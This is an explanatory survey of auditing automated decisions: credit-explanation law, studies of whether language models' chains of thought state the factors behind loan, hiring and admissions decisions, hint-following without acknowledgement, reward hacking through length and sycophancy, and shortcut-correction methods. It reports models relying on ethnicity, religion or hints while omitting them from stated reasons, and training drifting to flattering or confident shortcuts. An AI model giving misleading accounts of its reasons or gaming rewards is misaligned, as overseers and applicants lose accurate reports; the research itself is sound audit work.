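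None of these precautions helps with a feature that nobody tests. UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can express, so it would miss most differences in topic or style. Ravuru and Srivastava ran its first three steps on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In one of the six parts, none of 95 candidates passed. The researchers could not tell whether the answers had no superficial patterns or the programs could not express them. The agent that proposes its own tests is less restricted, but it can test only features that it comes up with and that an image generator can draw.

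### Legal duties to give reasons

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific main reasons. The lender must either provide them or explain how to request them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without mentioning how many years would have been enough.

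The commentary allows lenders to choose the reasons in several ways, such as finding the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants. This is straightforward for a scorecard that adds up points, where the shortfall on a factor is how much the score would rise if the applicant had average points on it. For a neural network, the lender has to estimate these effects with an attribution method or by editing the input, so the reasons can depend on the method.

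In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used in lending can act as proxies for unfair practices, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A credit denial notice may accurately cite rental history without revealing that it acted as a proxy. The applicant's rights in such a case also depend on how the lender obtained the record.

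Some states are adding their own rules. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks in the state to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show a customer all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan or an account, and provide a way to correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Customers will not be able to tell from the data alone which entries changed the outcome.

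European law has moved closer to counterfactual explanations. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice reached a different conclusion in case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone company refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be sufficient. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

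Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for a clear explanation when an organisation makes a decision on the basis of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation covers the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, but it must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not prescribe a way to test whether the explanation is accurate. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems, which makes it less clear how widely people can already use it.

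## Whether language models state the factors that decide their answers

A bank that has to explain its refusals could have a language model decide each application and write down the reasons. Many language models already write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. This seems to offer a way around opacity because people can read the text, unlike the model's parameters. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI the share was 38%.

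For an audit, a chain of thought is faithful if it gives the factors that change the answer as reasons, rather than just mentioning them. Suppose a model notes that an applicant is divorced, then refuses the loan because of high debts. If it would have approved the same application from a married person, its stated reason is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible. As Šekrst and Geld point out, training a model to produce text alongside a process does not make that text a report on the process.

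*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a chain of thought necessary if changing it changes the answer, and notes that a necessary chain of thought can still omit information that matters. For example, a model might have to work out an applicant's debt ratio in writing, but not mention that the applicant's religion affects whether it judges that ratio too high.

### Searching for factors that go unmentioned

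Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such factors. Like UNMASK, their method proposes features and edits the input, but it also checks whether the model gives the feature as a reason. It has six main steps:

1. **Propose factors.** Sort the applications into ten groups of similar texts and show three from each group to a language model, which suggests features that might sway a biased judge. It does not see any decisions.
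2. **Write pairs.** For each factor, a second model writes two versions of an application, one that strengthens the factor and one that removes or reverses it.
3. **Check the pairs.** A third model rates whether anything else changed. This step removed 235 of 556 factors. Pairs meant to vary a school's prestige, for instance, often changed the type of degree too.
4. **Drop factors the model openly uses.** Discard a factor if the model gives it as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses.
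5. **Compare decisions.** Run the model on both versions of 200 applications, then on more in later rounds. Drop the factor if the model cites it in more than 30% of the cases where the decision flips.
6. **Test the difference.** Check whether the flipped decisions favour one version more often than chance would explain.

### McNemar's test

The last step uses McNemar's test, which compares yes-or-no decisions on matched pairs. Suppose a model decides 1,000 loan applications, each in a formal and an informal version:

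| | Informal version approved | Informal version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Formal version approved | 560 | 70 |
| Formal version rejected | 30 | 340 |

The model approves 630 formal applications and 590 informal ones, a difference of 4 percentage points. In 900 cases the decision is the same both times, so these cases do not favour either version. The other 100 decisions flip. Some flips are accidental, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness and can decide the same case differently on a second run. But if formality made no difference, the flips should split about evenly. With b for the 70 and c for the 30, the test calculates

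(b − c)² / (b + c) = 40² / 100 = 16.

Chance would produce a value this large about six times in 100,000.

If an auditor tests 100 factors that have no effect and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05, about five will pass by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of factors tested, giving a limit of 0.0005 for 100 factors. The split of 70 to 30 still passes, but a split of 60 to 40, with a p-value of about 0.046, does not.

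Even a clear result does not show that the factor caused any particular flip. If the 30 flips against the formal version were accidents, about 30 of the 70 in its favour probably were too. Formality would then account for only about 40 of the 100 flips, and a model that reported its reasons accurately might cite it in only 40% of them. The 30% threshold is not far below that rate, so a citation rate of 2% is much better evidence of an omission than one of 25%.

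### Loans, jobs and university places

The researchers applied the method to seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models chose candidates to interview from 1,336 résumés, decided 2,500 synthetic loan applications, and decided 1,500 synthetic applications to a selective university. The search found 52 effects that the models mostly left unmentioned. They ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. Some are versions of the same effect, because the method tested gender separately through names, pronouns and explicit labels. The published examples include:

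| Task and model | Version favoured | Difference in acceptance, in points | Cited when the decision flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Loans, Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Loans, Gemma 3 12B | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |
| Admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Female applicant | 4.3 | 10.9% |
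| Hiring, QwQ-32B | Fluent Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |

In the religion test, the two versions of an application differed by one sentence about the applicant's faith. In the published example, Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. It did not give religion as a reason in either response.

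In the ethnicity test, a janitor applying for a loan reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model flagged the income as suspiciously high for the job and raised "potential fraud or misrepresentation". When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure a "strong income level" and approved the loan. A reader who saw only the first response would find nothing wrong with it, because it is reasonable to question such a high income for a janitor.

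The low citation rate for ethnicity is stronger evidence that the model leaves out deciding factors than the rate for religion is. The published p-value for religion implies that roughly 350 of 2,500 decisions flipped, about 220 towards the minority religion and 130 away from it. Religion might then account for only a quarter of the flips, so the citation rate of 12.4% is perhaps half what a fully candid model would show. For ethnicity, about 120 decisions flipped one way and 30 the other, so random flips cannot explain why the model cited it in only 1.7% of cases.

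The models stated most of the factors that affected their decisions. On loan decisions, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, responded significantly to 99 of the proposed factors and cited 96 of them. An ordinary model built on the same base cited 104 of 107. Both left out three, so training in reasoning did not make the stated reasons more complete in this test. But most of the omitted factors concerned race, gender and style, which a lender would particularly need to know about.

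The models other than Grok 4.1 Fast showed 22 unmentioned gender effects, all favouring women, and 21 effects of race, ethnicity or religion, all favouring the minority group. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this. Grok mentioned such attributes far more often, sometimes only to call them irrelevant. The method counts even a denial as a mention, so it would miss a model that wrote "ethnicity is not a factor" and then relied on ethnicity.

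The researchers tested whether the method can find hidden reliance by instructing Gemma 3 27B to secretly favour certain applicants. The method detected 34 of the 40 planted preferences. When they told the model to state its preference openly, the method correctly excluded all 40 cases.

### How reliable the effects are

Only 67% of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero, even though all of them passed a strict test. This is probably because the Agresti–Caffo formula used for the intervals treats the two sets of decisions as independent samples. For the 1,000 applications above, it gives 4 points plus or minus about 4.3, which includes zero. An interval that accounts for the pairing gives 4 points plus or minus 1.9, which excludes it. The effects whose published intervals include zero are therefore probably real.

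The sizes of these effects are less certain. Arcuschin and colleagues call them lower bounds because the strict test discards borderline results. But an effect is more likely to pass the test when chance has made it look larger, so the sizes of those that passed may be overestimated.

The edits can also carry other cues. In the published example of formal tone, the casual applicant wants a vacation to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal one wants to take the family and "create lasting memories", so the model may have responded to the mention of family rather than the tone. Adding Spanish to a résumé could signal language skill or ethnic background. The researchers also tested French, German and Mandarin, and Spanish had the largest effect in three of four models. That points towards ethnicity, but none of these differences was significant after correction for multiple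 tests.

The loan and university applications were invented, with some implausible combinations of details, and the hiring task used a single software job. Real applications could produce larger or smaller effects. A factor that models leave unmentioned in one setting may also be mentioned in another. When one model judged résumés, better English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of its responses.

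### A hiring test with realistic details

The résumés came from an earlier study that tested the effects of race and gender directly. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed the names on real résumés from information technology workers to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt also included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate.

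When the prompt contained little else, four open models treated the groups almost equally, with racial gaps below 2 points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 points, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. The gaps remained when the researchers deleted phrases about diversity from Meta's description of its culture.

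Writing out reasons sometimes reduced the gap. Three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included details about Meta and asked for only a yes or no answer. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their decisions, but returned when they were also told to be highly selective.

The researchers searched the explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and neither method found any mention of race or gender as a factor. They also examined Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning for 63 résumés on which its decision flipped with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of it acknowledged either. Even if only a quarter of those flips were due to race or gender, a model that accurately reported its reasons would have mentioned one or the other about 16 times.

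Karvonen and Marks then changed the open models' internal activations. For race and for gender, they found the direction u that separated the average activations of the two groups, and the midpoint b between the groups' average positions along it. They replaced every activation v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

If one group averages 3 along the direction and the other 1, the edit sets everyone to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Each direction was the difference between the groups' average activations on a separate set of invented scenarios, so finding it didn't require a sparse autoencoder. The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all cases. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

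The same edit worked on résumés with no names. Each had a line about an alumni network that linked the candidate either to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or to Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse until the researchers applied the edit. Colleges also differ in prestige, but the directions had come from explicit signals of race and gender, so the models were probably inferring race. The evidence has a gap because the researchers edited open models but read the reasoning of commercial ones.

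### Hints that models follow without saying so

Most research on faithfulness uses a simpler test, described in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025). The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the chain of thought counts as faithful only if it mentions the hint.

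Turpin and colleagues made the test well known in 2023 by showing that cues in a prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues extended it to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. The hints included an answer suggested by the user, an answer in data attached to the question, and an answer in what looked like leaked grading code. When DeepSeek-R1 followed a hint, it acknowledged the hint only 39% of the time.

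That percentage depends partly on which classifier or model judges the reasoning. Young (2026) applied three classifiers to 10,276 chains of thought in which a hint had influenced the answer, and concluded that faithfulness is not an objective property with a single value for each model. In 2026, Redwood Research's *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reran the tests with the six hints and could not reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 figures. The result came close to the original figure when Claude 3 Opus judged the reasoning, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same reasoning much more faithful.

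Anthropic had reported that its recent models hardly used such hints any more. Redwood Research tested thirty models, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and found that all still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models did so relatively often and rarely mentioned it. But users can see only a summary of the reasoning of many of the newest models, and the full text may mention hints that the summary leaves out.

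A hint beside an exam question is also easier to notice and describe than a detail buried in a file. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, along with information about the user's views. The information was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and it came either in the user's message or through a tool the model had called. The researchers then checked whether the model recorded a decision to tailor its answer to the user. Their main measure is

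unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that match the user's view × (1 − share of those that record the decision).

If half the answers match the user's view and 60% of those record the decision, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) match the user's view without recording the decision. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the user's view from raw material or when it came through a tool. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record it more often. A loan file resembles the harder conditions because nothing in it labels the applicant's name or style as a hint.

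### Incomplete or misleading

Zaman and Srivastava object that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still describe much of what the model did. They took responses that failed the hint test and replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it did not mention the hint.

They also sampled many responses to each question. When the hint was that "a Stanford professor" favoured an answer, at least one of 16 responses from a small Gemma model mentioned the professor close to 90% of the time. However, a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its responses would reach 89% on this measure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and a loan applicant normally gets only one response. Sampling more responses made little difference when the hint was in attached data or took the form of black squares.

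This objection fits the janitor's case. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* proposes that an unmentioned factor often nudges the reasoning as the model writes it, so the text is not purely a justification invented afterwards. The doubts about the janitor's income may well have led to the rejection, with his ethnicity affecting whether the model raised them. The written reason would then be a real step towards the decision but would still omit the factor an auditor was looking for.

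Some of the information that a model leaves out of its stated reasoning is available in its activations. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) found that probes of a model's activations before it had written any reasoning could predict whether it would use a hint, and did so as accurately as another model that had read the full text.

### When the answer needs written reasoning

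Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that these failures are limited, because a model can use a simple hint without mentioning it but has to work through a long calculation in its chain of thought, where a reader can see it. They tested this on Gemini models with simple hints, which stated a wrong answer, and complex hints, from which the models had to compute one. The models often followed the simple hints without saying so. They seldom followed the complex hints, and when they did, they often wrote out the calculation.

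In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families. They measured how often a model followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 38 percentage points with simple hints and 5 with complex ones. With complex hints, the difference also fell close to zero for most other models, partly because they followed fewer of these hints. The experiment cannot distinguish a model that was unable to work out the hint from one that declined to use it.

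*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, removed much of that ambiguity. It used mathematics problems that the models could not solve without a clue, and a prompt that strongly encouraged them to use the clue. In 21,272 runs where the models needed written reasoning to understand the clue, only three chains of thought plausibly omitted both the steps and any mention of the clue. METR also built a detector that read the reasoning without seeing the clue. It recognised 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. It also recognised about 99% of the runs that used clues simple enough to understand at once, even though the models often failed to acknowledge those clues.

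This is good evidence that readers can catch a model doing something complicated, such as planning sabotage, but it is less reassuring about loan decisions. When a model reaches the answer to a problem it cannot solve, there is an obvious gap in its reasoning. But a model that refuses a loan can nearly always cite a real debt or a middling credit score, and it needs no calculation to respond to a name, a sentence about religion or an informal tone.

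## What happens when a feature is removed or penalised

When an audit shows that a model relies on an irrelevant feature, developers can delete the feature or penalise the model for using it. A second audit may then find no reliance on that feature, even if the model still does not base its decisions on core features. The model may recover the same information from other inputs, switch to a different shortcut, or lose useful information along with the shortcut.

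### Deleting a column

Suppose half of a bank's applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and each group is split evenly between low, middle and high incomes. In the past the bank approved everyone with a high income, refused everyone with a low income, and approved people with middle incomes only if they belonged to group A. A model trained on these decisions, with group membership among its inputs, learns to repeat them exactly.

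The bank now deletes the column and retrains. Five other columns, such as postcode and school, each point to the right group for 80% of applicants, and their errors are independent. These columns are proxies, because they carry information about the deleted one. For middling incomes, the best way to reproduce the old decisions is to go by the majority of the five, which is right with probability

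10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ = 0.942.

| | With the group column | Without it | Without it and two of the five proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling incomes approved, group A | 100% | 94.2% | 89.6% |
| Middling incomes approved, group B | 0% | 5.8% | 10.4% |
| Decisions that stay the same, all applicants | 100% | 98.1% | 96.5% |

An auditor can no longer test the model by editing the group column, because it isn't an input. Editing one proxy at a time also reveals little, because it changes a decision only when the other four are evenly split, which happens for about 15% of middling-income applicants. To see the pattern, the auditor has to compare approval rates between the groups, so somebody must record each applicant's group even though the model isn't allowed to use it.

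Real proxies can be just as effective. Race was not an input to the hospital algorithm that predicted the cost of care, yet Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, language models given no names still favoured candidates whose résumés mentioned an alumni network at a historically Black college.

### How length came to count as quality

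Developers of language models often penalise a feature instead of deleting it, because a feature such as the length of an answer has no column to delete. The penalty usually applies to a reward model, a model trained on human preferences whose scores are used to train a language model. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, describe the standard procedure, which has three steps:

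1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer.
2. Developers train the reward model to score the preferred answer higher. It is usually a copy of a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

With r for the reward model's score, the loss for one comparison in the second step is

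−log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the reward model gives an 88% probability to the person's choice, and the loss is about 0.13.

A reward model's loss depends on which answer readers preferred, not why. Longer answers often contain more of what readers want, so readers tend to prefer them, and the model can lower its loss by rewarding length itself. In the same way, it can learn to reward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

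The third step can turn a small bonus into a large change in behaviour. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving far from the original language model. The ideal result of training is then

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β).

If two answers are equally likely at first and β is 0.5, the answer that earns one extra point of reward becomes e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other.

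Attempts to remove the preference for length have sometimes overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had five reward models choose between a right and a wrong answer to maths problems. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, and the right answers were either short (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should choose the right answer equally often whether it is short or padded. An older model chose it much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose makers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was padded.

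All five also preferred direct wrong answers to wrong answers that began "I'm not entirely sure". When the right answer began that way, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

### A length penalty that made answers worse

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what a length penalty does to the language model trained with it. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and one of the newer reward models from the maths test. They changed the reward to

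reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100),

where a token is a word or part of a word. The language model wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. The researchers trained it for 600 steps with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value.

| | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
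| Accuracy, multiple choice | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, trivia in free text | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence, trivia | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The AUC is the probability that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one. The answers became shorter, as intended, and a multiple-choice test would have shown no harm. But the model got more trivia questions wrong, and its stated confidence rose slightly. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence close to their original values, so the penalty caused the change.

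Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which training shifts from the penalised feature to another that the reward model favours. A length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and reward models already prefer answers that don't hedge.

The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, but 15 of the extra 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The experiment did not test whether the reward model's tendency to score confident wording higher caused the change, or whether the language model refused more questions. The accuracy of 41% has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covered only one small language model and one reward model.

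Other shortcuts to a high reward were available. A separate audit cited by Lamparth and colleagues found that the reward model favoured ten features that a stronger language model judged to be faults, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official. They also cite a 2025 experiment that used the same kind of length penalty on three other language models. The models' answers still got worse late in training. The researchers attributed this to excessive refusals, but did not compare these with refusals in a model trained without the penalty.

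A length penalty may also shift reliance to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so the penalty could favour them. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned a right answer when the user objected.

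### Why a fixed audit set cannot settle the question

Most tests of reward models use a fixed set of answers collected before the fix. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish a successful fix from a shift to another shortcut or from an overcorrection, which lowers the quality of answers without such a shift. This holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set.

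A simple case from the paper shows why. Suppose a reward model scores an answer as

a × length + b × confidence + w × quality,

and only quality matters. The fix removes the first term. In the language model's answers before training, all three features have a variance of 1, and length has a correlation of ρ with confidence and σ with quality. Training with the corrected reward model instead of the original one then changes the average confidence by −ρa/β and the average quality by −σa/β.

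The reward for length had also encouraged whatever came with length in that language model's answers. If its longer answers were less confident, removing the reward makes it more confident. If its longer answers were better, removing the reward makes them worse. With a and β both equal to 1, four language models could respond as follows:

| ρ | σ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
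|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful fix |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Better answers, but with a shift to confidence |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful shift to confidence |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

All four rows can have the same reward model, fix and audit set, and therefore the same scores on the audit set. Only the language model that learns from the reward differs.

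The theorem shows that such cases exist, but it doesn't show that fixed tests are useless. In one experiment that the paper cites, researchers compared ten reward models' accuracy on a standard benchmark with how well they performed in use. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward models were used to pick the best of several answers and 0.61 when they were used to train a language model. So benchmark accuracy is informative, but the correlations are low enough that a fix could pass the test and still fail in use.

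To resolve the ambiguity, an auditor can use both the original and the corrected reward model and compare the resulting answers. The auditor needs to measure the changes in true quality and in every other suspected shortcut. By a second theorem, these measurements are enough to identify the outcome. This is almost true by definition, since the paper defines the outcomes by those two changes, but developers can use it to decide what to report. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two language models from different families.

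Even then, the auditor can only rule out a shift to the features on the list. The measurements are also averages, so they could miss a change that raises the model's confidence in some answers and lowers it in others.

None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all this evidence. Five lowered true quality in at least one setting, two of them in the group's own tests. Another 12 improved the answers, but their developers did not report what happened to a stated list of other features. For the other 13, no one had measured how the fix changed the quality of the answers, or measured confidence in them. Some of these methods may well have succeeded, but the published results can't establish that.

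### Passing the check and failing in use

One of the fixes the group retested fits a smooth curve of reward against length, using answers to many prompts, and subtracts the curve from the scores. It worked by its own standard, reducing the average size of the correlation between reward and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037.

The researchers then had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. Among answers to one prompt, the average size of the correlation had risen slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three of the models had switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. This is probably because prompts differ in the length and scores of their answers, so a curve fitted across prompts can subtract the wrong amount when the model chooses between answers to one prompt. The effects on quality were mostly small, but on maths problems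 one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%.

The other fix, from Fein and colleagues, edits the reward model's activations, much as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender. It removes the direction that separates the average activation for long right answers from the average for short ones. In the best-of-64 test on general prompts, this moved the correlation towards zero in all five reward models. Four of them then chose better answers, but the fifth model's new choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with its earlier ones. The teams behind the method and the test share several members, so an independent test would be useful.

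The same procedure reduced the penalty for hedging and the preference for answers in certain positions. It did not work well for sycophancy or for a reward model's preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that no single direction captures these last two biases because they depend on context. Agreeing with a user is a fault only if the user is wrong, so removing all signs of agreement would also remove useful information.

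Yang and colleagues propose a method that does not require anyone to name the biases. It divides a reward model's internal representation into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the representation to make that predictor fail. The researchers report less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. However, the method still learns what matters from people's choices. If people chose longer answers, length helps to predict their choices, so the training objective favours keeping information about length in the part that determines the reward.

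### Correcting a classifier with few counterexamples

Researchers who know the shortcut can test a correction on examples from the minority group, but in practice these may be very rare. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods under such conditions, using 18-layer image networks they trained from scratch.

Four of the datasets had 1,000 images each, in two versions. The shortcuts were the brightness behind a coloured square, the opacity of a watermark on pictures of smiling people, gender in a test for blond hair, and the colour tint of tissue slides from different hospitals. In the first version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of images in both classes. In the second, one class was split evenly between the two values of the shortcut, while 98% of the other class had the same value. Each minority group, meaning the remaining 2% of a class, had only eight images for training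 and two for validation, the set used to choose between candidate models. A fifth dataset contained 1,507 images of ovarian follicles, in which size was a naturally occurring shortcut for maturity.

The methods work as follows:

- Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, gives more weight to groups with a high loss. It aims to minimise the largest group loss instead of the average loss.
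- Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on balanced data.
- P-ClArC finds the direction v that represents the shortcut in the network's activations and projects it out.
- RR-ClArC adds a penalty proportional to (∇f(h) · v)², which grows with the output's sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, edits each image until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the edit probably altered a shortcut, and the new image joins the training data with its original label.

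The first four methods need group labels, which record both the correct answer and the shortcut for each image. With accurate labels, the average accuracy over the four groups in some of the tests was:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, both classes one-sided | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
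| Blond hair, one class one-sided | 76.2% | 76.9% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 78.6% | 87.2% |
| Tissue slides, one class one-sided | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |

CFKD did best in six of the nine tests, and RR-ClArC was second overall. However, CFKD had a strong advantage because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on balanced data. Bender had also helped to develop the method. Deep feature reweighting was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse images from the original training. For most datasets it had only 32 images, which the network usually already classified perfectly, leaving almost no loss to correct. It came second on the follicle data, where it had 93 images per group.

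Average accuracy across groups can also rise while accuracy in the worst group falls. In one watermark test, Group DRO raised the average from 51.3% to 56.3%, but the worst group dropped from 7.3% to 4.8%.

Accurate group labels are rarely available outside an experiment, so Delzer and Bender also tried to obtain them with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. This worked well only for the squares. In one watermark test, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there. For the blond-hair task, the clusters often reflected background colour instead of gender, and for some tissue slides they reflected a black bar across the image. These may have been further, unplanned shortcuts, which a correction aimed at gender or tint would not have addressed. With SpRAy labels, RR-ClArC reached only 68.8% on the follicles, less than the uncorrected network.

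Two validation images per minority group are also too few to choose between corrected models. A model that is right on 30% of a minority group has a 9% chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, there is an 85% chance that at least one gets both right. In one of the blond-hair tests, Delzer and Bender tried P-ClArC at different layers of the network. Correcting an early layer gave the best results on the validation images, but correcting a layer in the middle of the network worked better on the large test set.
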